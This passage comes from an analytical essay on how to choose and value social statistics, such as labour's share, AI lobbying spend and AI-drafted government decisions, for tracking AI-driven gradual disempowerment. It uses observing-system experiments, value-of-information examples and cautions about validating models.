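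The remaining candidates cover culture and government, where regular statistics are scarcest. The first is the share of widely read, watched or heard material that AI produced. It would capture some of the influence that surveys miss, because people often don't know whether AI wrote the article they are reading. The analyst should weight each item by its audience, because AI can produce a million pages that nobody opens, and these would dominate a simple count.

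The main source of error would be the software that tells AI-made text from human text. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of AI-made articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 10% of the articles, the software would flag 12.5% of the total. The analyst can work back to the truth with

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

which gives 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. If she believed the false alarm rate was 3%, she would get 12.3%. An error of 2 to 3 points is therefore easy to make. It would also drift, since newer models write text that is harder to detect, and the analyst might see a fall in AI-made content that came entirely from missed cases. Articles that a person and an AI wrote together add a further problem of definition.

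The second candidate is the share of official decisions that AI drafts, such as benefit rulings, planning permissions and regulations. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, but each system is one entry, whether it handles ten cases or a million. A better way to measure the share would be to take a random sample of decisions each year and find out whether AI wrote the first draft of each. With 500 decisions and a true share of 20%, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. Concealment could cause a larger error. If a quarter of the officials who used AI didn't admit it, the published figure would be 15%.

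This indicator describes a link, because workers who lose economic power may lose political influence more easily if the government needs fewer people to run it. The analyst could represent this as

coupling from labour to politics = c₀ + m × (share of decisions drafted by AI),

where c₀ is the coupling when people draft everything and m is how much AI drafting changes it. The indicator then tells her when to expect a stronger coupling, but it adds another unknown, m. She could best estimate m by comparing countries or regions that adopt AI drafting at different times.

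Labour's share of tax revenue describes the same link, through the government's dependence on workers' taxes. It needs no new survey, because finance ministries already record receipts by type of tax. An analyst could add income tax on wages to social security contributions and divide the sum by total tax revenue. The accounts are precise to within a few tenths of a percentage point, but splitting income tax between wages and investments takes some estimation, so it is safer to assume an error of 1 point. The indicator's weakness is that it falls almost automatically when labour's share of income does, so it adds information only when governments change their tax rates or tax AI companies differently.

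### Which couplings the candidates can inform

To estimate the coupling between labour and politics in either direction, the analyst needs labour's share and some measure of political influence. Only the timing of changes in the two measures can separate the directions, so frequent data help more here than they did for estimating a slow variable's level. If labour's share falls in spring and lobbying rises in autumn, quarterly figures show which came first, but yearly figures put both changes in the same year. The couplings that involve reliance on AI depend on a yearly survey with two readings so far, so their direction will take much longer to establish.

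A publication delay of five weeks or even six months hardly affects an estimate that needs ten years of data, although it would matter for an early-warning system.

The errors in the table are typical sizes for a single reading. The errors in the last five rows are assumptions, and an OSSE should vary them widely.

| Indicator | Publisher and record | Delay | Latest figure | Rough error | Role in the model |
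|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly since 1947 | 5 weeks | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 0.5 points, plus slow drift | Measures W, which is a driver of politics and reliance on AI and an outcome of both |
| AI lobbying spend | US disclosure filings, quarterly; EU register, yearly | 3 weeks in the US | $7.5 million for three companies (third quarter of 2026) | 25% as a measure of spending, much more as a measure of influence | Measures P, which is an outcome of labour and reliance on AI and a driver of both |
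| AI election spending | US election filings; AI super PACs since 2025 | Days to weeks | $62.8 million on candidates (2026 election) | A factor of 2 | Measures P, but poorly |
| Weekly use of chatbots for news | Reuters Institute, yearly; figures for 2025 and 2026 | Published each June | 10% globally | 0.7 points per country, plus drift | Measures I, which is an outcome of labour and politics and a driver of both |
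| AI's share of GDP | No standard official series | None yet | Very roughly 0.1–0.3% in the US | A factor of 2 or more | Measures A, the common driver |
| Firms' use of AI | US Census Bureau, every two weeks since 2023; Eurostat, yearly | Weeks in the US, months in the EU | Depends on the definition | 5 points | Measures the driver between A and W |
| AI-made share of widely read content | No regular series | None yet | None | 2–3 points, plus drift | Measures the part of I that surveys miss |
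| Share of official decisions drafted by AI | No regular series | None yet | None | 5 points, mostly from concealment | Describes the link from labour to politics |
| Labour's share of tax revenue | Calculated from finance ministries' accounts, yearly | Months | Varies by country | 1 point | Describes the link from labour to politics |

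## Is narrowing uncertainty the right goal?

Variance reduction and expected information gain score an indicator by how much it reduces uncertainty about a coupling, even if no one would act differently as a result. Some statisticians defend learning as a goal in itself, while decision analysts value information only if it could change a choice. The two approaches can rank the same indicators in opposite orders.

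### Learning for decisions nobody can foresee

An agency that starts a survey in 2026 can't know what choices governments will face in 2036. Lindley (1977), in *The distinction between inference and decision*, argued that this matters less than it seems, because every decision that depends on an unknown quantity needs the same input, the probability of each value of that quantity given the data. Statisticians can work this out once, and each decision maker can combine it with their own options and preferences. A good estimate of the coupling from labour to politics would serve both a parliament considering limits on lobbying and a union deciding how to spend its political budget. *Active Inference with People* (2026) explains when information gain is a suitable target by quoting Lindley's earlier description of experiments whose goal "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge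 about the world".

Sometimes one source of data is better for every purpose. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) explains a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the 1950s: one source is at least as useful as another for every decision if, and only if, adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. For example, a survey of 8,000 people is at least as useful as a survey of 2,000 with the same questions, because discarding 6,000 people's answers at random would reproduce the smaller survey.

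The earlier example with three invented indicators passes too, because its relationships were linear and its errors normally distributed. Measuring labour's share and lobbying spend is at least as useful as measuring labour's share and reliance on AI for any decision that depends only on the coupling. Most real pairs of indicators cannot be ranked this way, so the best choice depends on the decision.

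### When a reading can't change the choice

The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice without a reading, minus the average expected loss from the best choices with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering expensive restrictions on AI companies. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the coupling from labour to politics is strong. Acting leads to a loss of 10 in either case. Not acting leads to a loss of 50 if the coupling is strong and no loss if it is weak. Without a reading, not acting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the government acts and loses 10.

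Now suppose it can buy an indicator that is right 80% of the time.

- The reading is "strong" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. The chance of a strong coupling rises to 63%, not acting would cost 31.6 on average, and the government acts.
- The reading is "weak" with probability 62%. The chance of a strong coupling falls to 9.7%, not acting costs only 4.8 on average, and the government doesn't act.

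The expected loss is 0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 4.84 = 6.8, so the indicator is worth 3.2.

If the loss from not acting on a strong coupling is 200 instead of 50, the indicator is worth nothing, although its expected information gain is 0.24 bits in both cases. Even after a "weak" reading, the average loss from not acting would be 19.4, so the government acts whatever the reading. The indicator would have to be right more than 89% of the time to change that choice. It is also worth nothing if the loss from not acting on a strong coupling is below about 16, because the government would then not act even after a "strong" reading.

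The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Suppose a sensitive alarm goes off for 98% of strong couplings but also for half of the weak ones. It provides less information, 0.20 bits, but when it doesn't go off, the coupling is very likely to be weak.

| Loss from not acting on a strong coupling | Value of the indicator that is right 80% of the time | Value of the sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
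| 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.4 |

Someone who expects gradual disempowerment to be irreversible would put the loss near the bottom of the table or far below it, and so should prefer the alarm. If the loss is large enough, no result from an affordable indicator of the coupling could justify inaction. Data on which restrictions work might still be valuable, because they could change what the government does.

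### Cost, delay and data that nobody can recover

Information per dollar can rank indicators, but it can't show when to stop buying them, because bits and dollars are different units. The value of information is in the same units as the cost, so the two can be compared directly. For example, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends that researchers stop enrolling patients when the expected value of the next group's data falls below the cost of collecting it.

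Cost can also reverse the ranking of two indicators. When the loss is 50, an indicator that is right 70% of the time is worth 1.3. If it costs 0.2 and the more accurate indicator costs 2.5, the net gains are 1.1 and 0.7, so the less accurate one is the better purchase.

Delay can do the same. Suppose the loss of 50 builds up evenly over ten years, and that acting costs 10 at any time and prevents whatever loss remains. The indicator that is right 80% of the time is worth 3.2 if the reading comes immediately, 2.0 if it comes after a year and 0.8 after two years. If the wait is three years, the government does better to act at once, and the reading is worth nothing. A reading today from the 70% indicator is therefore worth more than one from the 80% indicator in two years. Delay is a serious problem for couplings, which may take a decade of data to estimate.

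Slow data keep more of their value if the government can reverse its policy. If it pays the 10 in equal instalments over ten years and can stop at any time, it can act now and stop if the reading is "weak". A reading after three years is then worth 2.2 instead of nothing. Restrictions with an expiry date would suit slow indicators better than permanent restrictions would.

Some data can't be collected later. Suppose a record of lobbying is worth 3 and a survey of how people form their opinions is worth 2, and an agency can afford one this year and the other in 2030. It should buy the survey first, because it can still compile this year's lobbying record in 2030. It should rank indicators by what it would lose by waiting rather than by their total value. It could also store raw material cheaply, such as a dated sample of widely read articles, and later use better software to estimate how many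 of them AI wrote.

Interruptions cause a similar loss. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, note that successive satellites often differ slightly in calibration. If one stops before its replacement starts, scientists can't compare the two directly and correct for the difference. A survey that changes its questions has the same problem unless the agency asks the old and new questions together for a while.

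### How weather agencies weigh usefulness

NOAA's main tool for comparing its observing systems across all its work is the Value Tree, the expert survey suggested in the first section as an alternative to an OSSE. According to NOAA (2016), the agency interviewed about 500 experts, who rated how well some 1,100 products, such as storm warnings and fish stock assessments, met their users' needs. The experts also estimated how far each product's rating would fall if any one source of data disappeared. Managers gave more weight to important products, such as a life-saving warning, than to routine forecasts. Software then combined the ratings with operating costs to find the sets of observing systems that perform best for each budget.

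The method takes into account what data are used for, which an ordinary OSSE does not. But NOAA lists serious limitations. It had not calibrated the experts' judgements against experiments with real data. Existing systems tend to score higher than new ones because more products already rely on them. The survey covered only NOAA's own staff and products, so it undervalued observatories whose main users are outside the agency, such as those that supply climate researchers. For the same reasons, a similar survey of social indicators would probably favour labour's share of income over a new survey of chatbot use.

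The experts also tended to say that losing almost any source would be very damaging. For a typical product, the separate losses added up to more than 100% of its rating, and in a few cases to as much as 2,000%. NOAA generally scales such totals down to 150%. But a total above 100% can be correct. In the example with labour's share and lobbying spend, removing labour's share loses all of the variance reduction and removing lobbying spend loses about a third of it, which adds up to 136%.

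A newer NOAA tool, ASPEN, compares what an instrument delivers with what its users need. Boukabara and Hoffman (2022), in *Optimizing Observing Systems Using ASPEN*, calculate a score for each feature:

score = (performance − least useful level) / (most useful level − least useful level).

ASPEN's scores range from 0 to 1. For global forecasts, the useful range of horizontal resolution is 50 to 2 kilometres, so an instrument with a resolution of 26 kilometres scores 0.5, and one with a resolution of 2 kilometres or finer scores 1. ASPEN weights the scores by importance, adds them up and divides the total by the cost. Its list of features includes delay and how long a record stays comparable, and an analyst could score social indicators on both.

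Neither tool simulates how an observation affects people. Zeng and colleagues point out that OSSEs usually weight all places, times and circumstances equally, so a better forecast for empty ocean can count as much as one for a city. In 2020 they recommended extending OSSEs to effects on lives and property, which would correct this. They also advise using OSSEs alongside the Value Tree, and add that money is not the main consideration for some national priorities, such as saving lives.

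*Proof-of-concept quantitative assessment of the socio-economic benefits and cost-effectiveness* (2025) takes a step in this direction, using ASPEN rather than an OSSE. It converts scores for very short-range forecasting into lives saved and compares them with the cost of different sets of satellites. It estimates that current observations save more than 1,000 lives a year in US weather disasters, though the error bars are very large. Converting a better estimate of a political coupling into human welfare would be even harder, because people disagree about what counts as a loss of influence.

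### Putting a price on climate and census data

Cooke and colleagues valued CLARREO, a proposed NASA satellite mission, by what governments might do with its data. CLARREO would measure the rate of global warming more accurately than existing satellites. The researchers sampled 924 possible values of climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. For each value, they calculated when CLARREO and the existing satellites would establish, with 95% confidence, that warming exceeded 0.2°C per decade. They assumed that the world would then switch to whichever of three lower-emission paths had the greatest expected net benefit.

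CLARREO's value is the gain from switching earlier. It came to $9.0 trillion in 2008 dollars with future benefits discounted by 3% a year, $16.7 trillion at 2.5% and $1.07 trillion at 5%. In an earlier version of the calculation, a ten-year launch delay reduced the value by 27%.

Slides published by the Italian climate research centre CMCC (2019) put the additional cost of an advanced climate observing system at $200–250 billion over 30 years. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is about four times that. The cost of a whole system is the right comparison, because *Monetizing the Value of Science Missions* notes that societies act only when many kinds of observation agree. But the calculation assumes that governments will act on the evidence. If they ignored it, the satellite would be worth nothing by this method.

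Census studies instead start from existing uses of the data. *Valuing the Census* (Bakker 2014), written for Statistics New Zealand, added up eleven benefits, including better-targeted health funding and fewer buildings in the wrong place or built too early. After costs, they came to nearly NZ$1 billion over 25 years at a discount rate of 8%, or five dollars of net benefit for every dollar spent. The plausible range was NZ$480 million to NZ$1.78 billion. The ABS's *Research finds dollar value for the Australian Census* reports a similar result, six dollars of value for each dollar invested.

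These studies support spending on official statistics, but they estimate the value of the census as a whole, so they can't show whether adding a question about AI would be worth its cost. Bakker says that his report does not establish whether the present census is the best value for money.

### What each side can say to the other

Decision analysts can reply to Lindley that nobody ranks indicators by knowledge alone. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that choosing a measure of uncertainty implicitly chooses a set of decisions the data should be useful for. With variance, for example, an error of 0.1 in a coupling counts the same whether the couplings are weak or strong. But in the first section's arithmetic, that error changed the total loss far more when the couplings were strong. An analyst who cares about runaway losses should therefore measure her uncertainty about the total loss instead.

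Defenders of learning can reply that a value of zero is often misleading. When the loss is 200, the indicator that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing on its own, but two such indicators with independent errors are worth 2.2 together, because two "weak" readings would justify not acting. A decision analyst who scored them separately would reject both. Much of the evidence about a coupling will probably accumulate this way, with no single reading enough to change a policy.

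Analysts also leave out uses they don't know about. Cook (2024), in *Illuminating the intergenerational value of regular population censuses*, argues that cost-benefit analyses hide the value of population statistics because their producers have little connection with their users. Bakker's total, for instance, leaves out New Zealand's deprivation index, which relies on the census and helps direct support to vulnerable people.

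Both arguments depend on people using the data well. Iqbal and Rainforth show that more informative data can do harm when someone else acts on it by a fixed rule, which is a particular risk with public statistics. Suppose not acting on a strong coupling causes society a loss of 200, but the ministry counts only 50 of it. Without data, the ministry acts, and society's expected loss is 10. If an agency publishes the 80% indicator, the ministry no longer acts when the reading is "weak", and society's expected loss rises to 15.8. If the agency published the sensitive alarm instead, the expected loss would be 7.6. In a real-world counterpart, Cooke and colleagues found that if the world were committed to the most drastic of their emission cuts, earlier information would have a value of minus $1.2 trillion at a 5% discount rate, because it would bring forward a policy whose costs exceeded its benefits.

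When the decision maker is unknown, Iqbal and Rainforth suggest choosing the data that give the lowest average loss over the plausible decision rules, or the lowest loss in the worst case. An analyst can treat uncertain stakes similarly. If losses of 20, 50 and 200 are equally likely, and the government will know which applies before it decides, the sensitive alarm is worth 1.9 on average and the 80% indicator is worth 1.4. The alarm is the better choice even though it provides less information about the coupling.

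## Can the ranking be trusted without a validated model of society?

Any score for a social indicator, in bits or in dollars, depends on a model of society. Privé, who works on OSSEs at NASA, advises against running one "when you can't model the phenomena you are interested in", when you can't simulate the new observations, or when you can't assimilate them. Researchers studying AI and society can't do the first and can only partly do the other two.

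### Privé's three conditions

Being able to write equations for labour, politics and information doesn't mean an analyst can model how they behave. No model of AI's political effects has a forecasting record, and researchers disagree even about whether some links are positive or negative. Hoffman and Atlas warn that an unvalidated nature run can lead to wasted effort and incorrect conclusions.

She can simulate the observations for some indicators but not others. She can simulate measurements of labour's share of income and a survey of chatbot use, both with realistic errors, but she can't simulate how lobbying dollars relate to influence.

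A weather agency already runs the forecasting system that will receive a new satellite's data, and Hoffman and Atlas advise using that same system in the OSSE. No government runs a system that turns social indicators into estimates of couplings. A few lines of code can update such an estimate, but ministers would read the published figures alongside newspapers and advice from officials, so a score that assumes ideal statistical use may overstate what they would learn.

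Taken strictly, Privé's advice rules out using an OSSE to decide which social indicators to fund, but it allows more modest uses of synthetic data. One of her reasons for running OSSEs is to study how an estimation system behaves when the analyst knows the truth. For example, an analyst could check whether a method can recover a coupling at all from ten years of synthetic data. Moradi and colleagues add that assimilating synthetic data is not enough to make a full OSSE, so this kind of exercise might need a more modest name.

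### Results that hold only inside the simulation

Privé also cautions that an OSSE's results have "no concrete connection to the real world" until someone validates the system. A ranking can pass every internal test and still lack that connection. Iskrev and Ritto checked their ranking of economic data by simulating 400 samples of 150 periods each from a model, then estimating the model's parameters from six sets of four series. For the six parameters of most interest, the sets ranked in exactly the predicted order. The best set had an average error of 0.132, close to the predicted 0.120. This confirms that they did the calculation correctly, but because the same model generated the data, the test can't show whether the order would hold in a real economy.

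Some conclusions depend less on the details of the model. If the coupling and the AI industry's influence affect labour's share only through their product, no amount of data on labour's share can separate them, whatever their values. Such conclusions are more reliable than a claim that one indicator removes 24.5 percentage points more variance than another.

Even these warnings need checking over a wide range of parameter values. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between parameters that can be estimated from data in principle and those that can be estimated in practice. In nonlinear models, whether a parameter can be estimated may depend on the parameters' values, so an indicator that works well when a coupling is weak might fail when it is strong. The paper also points out that poorly determined parameters can spoil predictions beyond the data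 used to fit the model, and most predictions about advanced AI are of this kind.

### When a ranking repeats the modeller's assumptions

A more specific worry is that the analyst will get back the beliefs she put in. Structural-demographic theory, which multiplies three measures into an index of political stress, is a real example. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) explain in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* how they calculate each measure for the United States. The potential for mass mobilisation rises when wages fall relative to output per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Competition among elites rises when elites become more numerous or their incomes fall relative to output per person. The state's distress combines government debt with distrust of government. Turchin and Korotayev calculated both the numbers and the incomes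 of elites from relative wages instead of measuring them directly.

Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, replaced the calculated values with measurements of the share of households earning more than $150,000 and the share of national income going to the top fifth of households. In the model, elite incomes peaked around 1987 and then fell steeply, but the measured incomes rose steadily. With the measured values, the stress index stayed flat instead of rising steeply after 2010.

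Georgescu's choices are open to dispute too. The top fifth of households is a broad definition of an elite, and a different measure, the number of law students per 10,000 people, gives a different path for elite numbers. Still, data on elite incomes cast doubt on the whole theory. Yet in an OSSE that used the original model as the truth, a survey of those incomes would have scored close to zero once wage data were available, because wages determine elite incomes almost exactly in that model.

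Testing a ranking against several models of society would catch this mistake only if at least one of them let elite incomes vary separately from wages. The analyst should therefore invite people who disagree with her to supply some of the models.

She must also decide how to combine the results. Iskrev and Ritto suggest averaging each set's score over all the parameter values considered plausible beforehand. This suits a single decision maker who accepts the probabilities assigned to those values, but anyone who rejects them can reject the average. For a public ranking, reporting only the comparisons that hold in every test is safer. That rule is strict because chance variation between runs can hide real differences. If the better indicator has a 90% chance of coming out ahead in each test, it will come out ahead in all of 16 independent tests only 18.5% of the time. More simulated runs in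 each test would reduce this problem.

The analyst should also vary each indicator's measurement error separately, because comparing only the two best cases and the two worst can hide a change in the ranking. In the example with three invented indicators, lobbying spend adds 24.5 points to the variance reduction from labour's share if its error variance is 0.25, and 4.3 points if it is 4. Reliance on AI adds 5.6 points if it has no error, and 1 point if its error variance is 1. Lobbying spend adds more when the two best cases or the two worst are compared, but its worst case adds less than the best case for reliance on AI. Unless the analyst can rule out that combination, she shouldn't report which of the two ranks higher.

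### Companies and governments respond to measurement

Unlike the atmosphere, companies might change their behaviour when they are observed. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If a government treated lobbying spend as a warning sign, AI companies could pay for think tanks and advertising instead.

An OSSE can include this response. Suppose companies move half of any increase in lobbying into channels they don't have to disclose, and the analyst doesn't know it. She believes labour's share and lobbying spend together remove 69.0% of the coupling's variance, but they actually remove 53.7%. The pair still does better than labour's share and reliance on AI, which remove 45.5%. The order reverses only if companies hide more than about two-thirds of the increase. In this case the hidden lobbying affects the scores more than the ranking,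 although the analyst would have to guess how much companies hide.

Policy can also change the couplings. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy they expect. A coupling between job losses and political influence might weaken if workers knew the government would automatically replace their lost wages.

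A successful policy can hide a coupling. If a government offset every loss of workers' political influence, the data would show no link between the economy and politics even if a strong one existed, just as the temperature record of a room with a good thermostat shows no sign that cold air outside cools the room. The analyst would therefore also need a record of what the government did. Nature runs in which the government reacts to published indicators would show how valuable that record is.

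Society can also change in ways that aren't a response to the data. Privé notes that by the time a new instrument is in use, both the network of other instruments and the forecasting models will have changed. For AI, the relationships being studied may have changed as well. If a new AI system or law has a 5% chance of altering a relationship each year, the chance that it will be the same after ten years is only 60%. Repeating the OSSE every year would keep the ranking up to date. An analyst can also simulate changes she can imagine, such as a tipping point in reliance on AI, but not those that nobody has thought of, so this objection can't be fully answered.

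### Testing the method on a past change

Hoffman and Atlas say that an experiment based on a single forecast can't produce statistically significant findings that anyone should act on. Advanced AI is also a single case, but an analyst could run a data-denial test on an earlier wave of technology. Meteorologists run such tests by leaving the same satellites' data out of both real and simulated forecasts, as Ide and colleagues did.

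Industrial automation is a good candidate. Georgescu cites research attributing about half of the fall in the US labour share between 1980 and 2016 to machines taking over workers' tasks. The spread of social media would be a better test of the links involving culture. For automation, the procedure might be:

1. Build the models using only what people knew in 1990, and run an OSSE to predict how much the loss of each data series would matter.
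2. Estimate the coupling between labour and politics from the real data for 1990–2016, using every available series, such as labour's share, union membership and campaign donations.
3. Withhold one series, estimate the coupling again, and repeat this for each of the others.
4. Compare the real effects with the predicted ones.

Nobody knows the true coupling for 1990–2016, so the analyst can't measure the error in her estimates. But she can measure how far they move when she withholds a series. If her model is correct, the average squared movement should equal the increase in the remaining variance.

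In the invented example, all three indicators together leave 28.6% of the coupling's variance. Without lobbying data, 54.5% remains, so withholding them should typically move the estimate by √(0.545 − 0.286), or 0.51 units. For reliance on AI, the typical movement should be only 0.16 units. If the real estimate moved by 0.8 units when she withheld reliance on AI, the model would almost certainly be wrong. A small movement would be much weaker evidence about the model, since it could be due to luck. With 20 independent countries, she could estimate the typical movement to within about 16%, but real countries aren't independent of one another.

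Guerron (2007), in *What You Match Does Matter*, did something close to the withholding step when he estimated a macroeconomic model from different sets of data. His estimates of one parameter, which describes how gradually the central bank changes interest rates, ranged from 0.06 to 0.76 depending on the data he used. In Iskrev and Ritto's simulations, the typical error in the corresponding parameter was 0.12 at most. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that estimates can vary far more with real data than a simulation implies.

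Leaving out a series also changed Guerron's conclusions about policy. When estimated without interest rate data, the model predicted that prices would fall sharply after the central bank loosened policy, the opposite of what economists normally expect. In Guerron's 2010 version, leaving out some series could make the model predict a recession after an improvement in technology. He did not use an OSSE to predict these effects beforehand, so his work shows that the choice of data matters, but not that anyone can forecast how.

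In epidemiology, the influenza study of US states came closer to a full test because the researchers checked their calculated choices by withholding real data. Much other work is tested only in simulation. For example, *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests a way of tracking epidemics on a real map, but with synthetic people, disease parameters and case reports.

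When the researchers in that experiment used the reports to correct only the simulated number of infections, the model followed the observed epidemic more closely, but errors in its parameters continued to affect the results. Matching an observed series is therefore weak evidence that a coupling is right. Anyone planning a data-denial test should also check whether withholding a series makes forecasts of later events worse.

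Even a successful data-denial test of automation would have limits. It can't cover data that nobody collected, such as a 1990 survey of how people formed their opinions, yet new indicators would fill gaps of exactly this kind. The people building the models would also know how the period turned out. And a method that worked for industrial robots might not work for AI systems, which can do office work and write political messages.

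### The record of large social models

If a large model had predicted social change well for decades, an analyst could treat its output as the truth with more confidence. World3 is the best-known candidate. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on whether economic growth could continue. It connects population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution. In its standard run, resources run out by the middle of this century, and industry, food supply and population then decline. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead.

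*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the model's scenarios with data for 1970–2000 and found the closest match with one that ends in collapse. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) later compared four scenarios with data and found that this one was no longer among the two closest. In both of those two, growth in welfare, food and industrial output stops within about a decade, but only one goes on to collapse. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, though often not by much.

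The scenarios separate clearly only after 2020, so almost fifty years after the book appeared, the data could barely distinguish between futures with very different causes and outcomes. A nature run could similarly reproduce the past despite having the wrong couplings, and its creators might not find out until the period they cared about had begun.

*Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) explains how much freedom the modellers had. Its author rebuilt World3 line by line and found about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and starting values. Many of the numbers that set the strength of the interactions are very uncertain, but the original team did no statistical analysis of this uncertainty. The form of an equation can matter as much as its numbers. Health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy in the model, and the modellers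 multiplied the four effects. If they had added them instead, a total loss of health services would have had a very different result.

Climate models also contain feedbacks and look decades ahead, but the article points out that they rest on well-understood physics, decades of carefully checked measurements and the work of several hundred scientists. Social models have no laws with the same predictive power.

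Structural-demographic theory has forecast better than World3, at least once. In 2010, Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so he was not projecting existing trends. After 2010, anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States increased about tenfold, and Britain followed a similar pattern. Turchin and Korotayev judge the forecast accurate.

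But a correct forecast doesn't prove that the model's couplings are correct. Georgescu found that the model's main variables explained only about 18% of the variation in US unrest. Unrest also rose after 2010 in France, Italy and Spain, at about the same time as in the United States and Britain, so a shared cause, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, might explain much of it. That may not matter to someone who only wants a warning of unrest, but it matters in an OSSE for couplings, because the scores depend on the mechanism.

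### Other ways to choose indicators

The alternatives to an OSSE also have weaknesses. A panel of experts could rank indicators in a few weeks and suggest some that no model contains. They might also notice practical problems, such as a disclosure law that is about to change. However, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella et al., 2023) found that social scientists' forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that the historical average would continue. The social scientists' forecasts were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

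Forecasting a trend is different from judging which data would be informative, so this is only indirect evidence against expert rankings. It does help in choosing the panel, because forecasts were more accurate when the scientists had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and relied on earlier data.

Experts also struggle to judge how indicators overlap, as the inflated losses in NOAA's survey suggest. They could instead estimate what an OSSE needs, such as the plausible signs of the couplings and the likely errors in each indicator. The simulation would then show which combinations of indicators are useful. Its results would still depend on the experts' beliefs, but other people could see their estimates and change them.

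Collecting whatever data are cheap requires no theory of society, and it builds long records that people may later use in unexpected ways. The US series on labour's share began in 1947, long before anyone could have wanted it for studying AI. But cheap data mostly come from existing administrative records, so they tend to cover what governments already track and miss people's opinions and habits.

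Theory can guide spending on those gaps. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, governments will neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, so data on how much governments depend on that work are an obvious thing to buy. But people may then collect only the data that matter under their theory. Canova and colleagues object to choosing economic data by hindsight because it makes the researcher's prior beliefs impossible to disprove. Someone convinced that disempowerment starts in the economy might never pay for the cultural data that could show otherwise.

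Still, theory can sometimes work better than a formal method. Canova and colleagues' procedure left out data on inflation and interest rates, which ordinary economic intuition would have kept, and Iskrev and Ritto's calculations supported the intuition. Uncertainty about how strongly a central bank responds to inflation falls by 54% when inflation data are added to the other six series, but by only 3% when output data, which the procedure recommended, are added to the other six.
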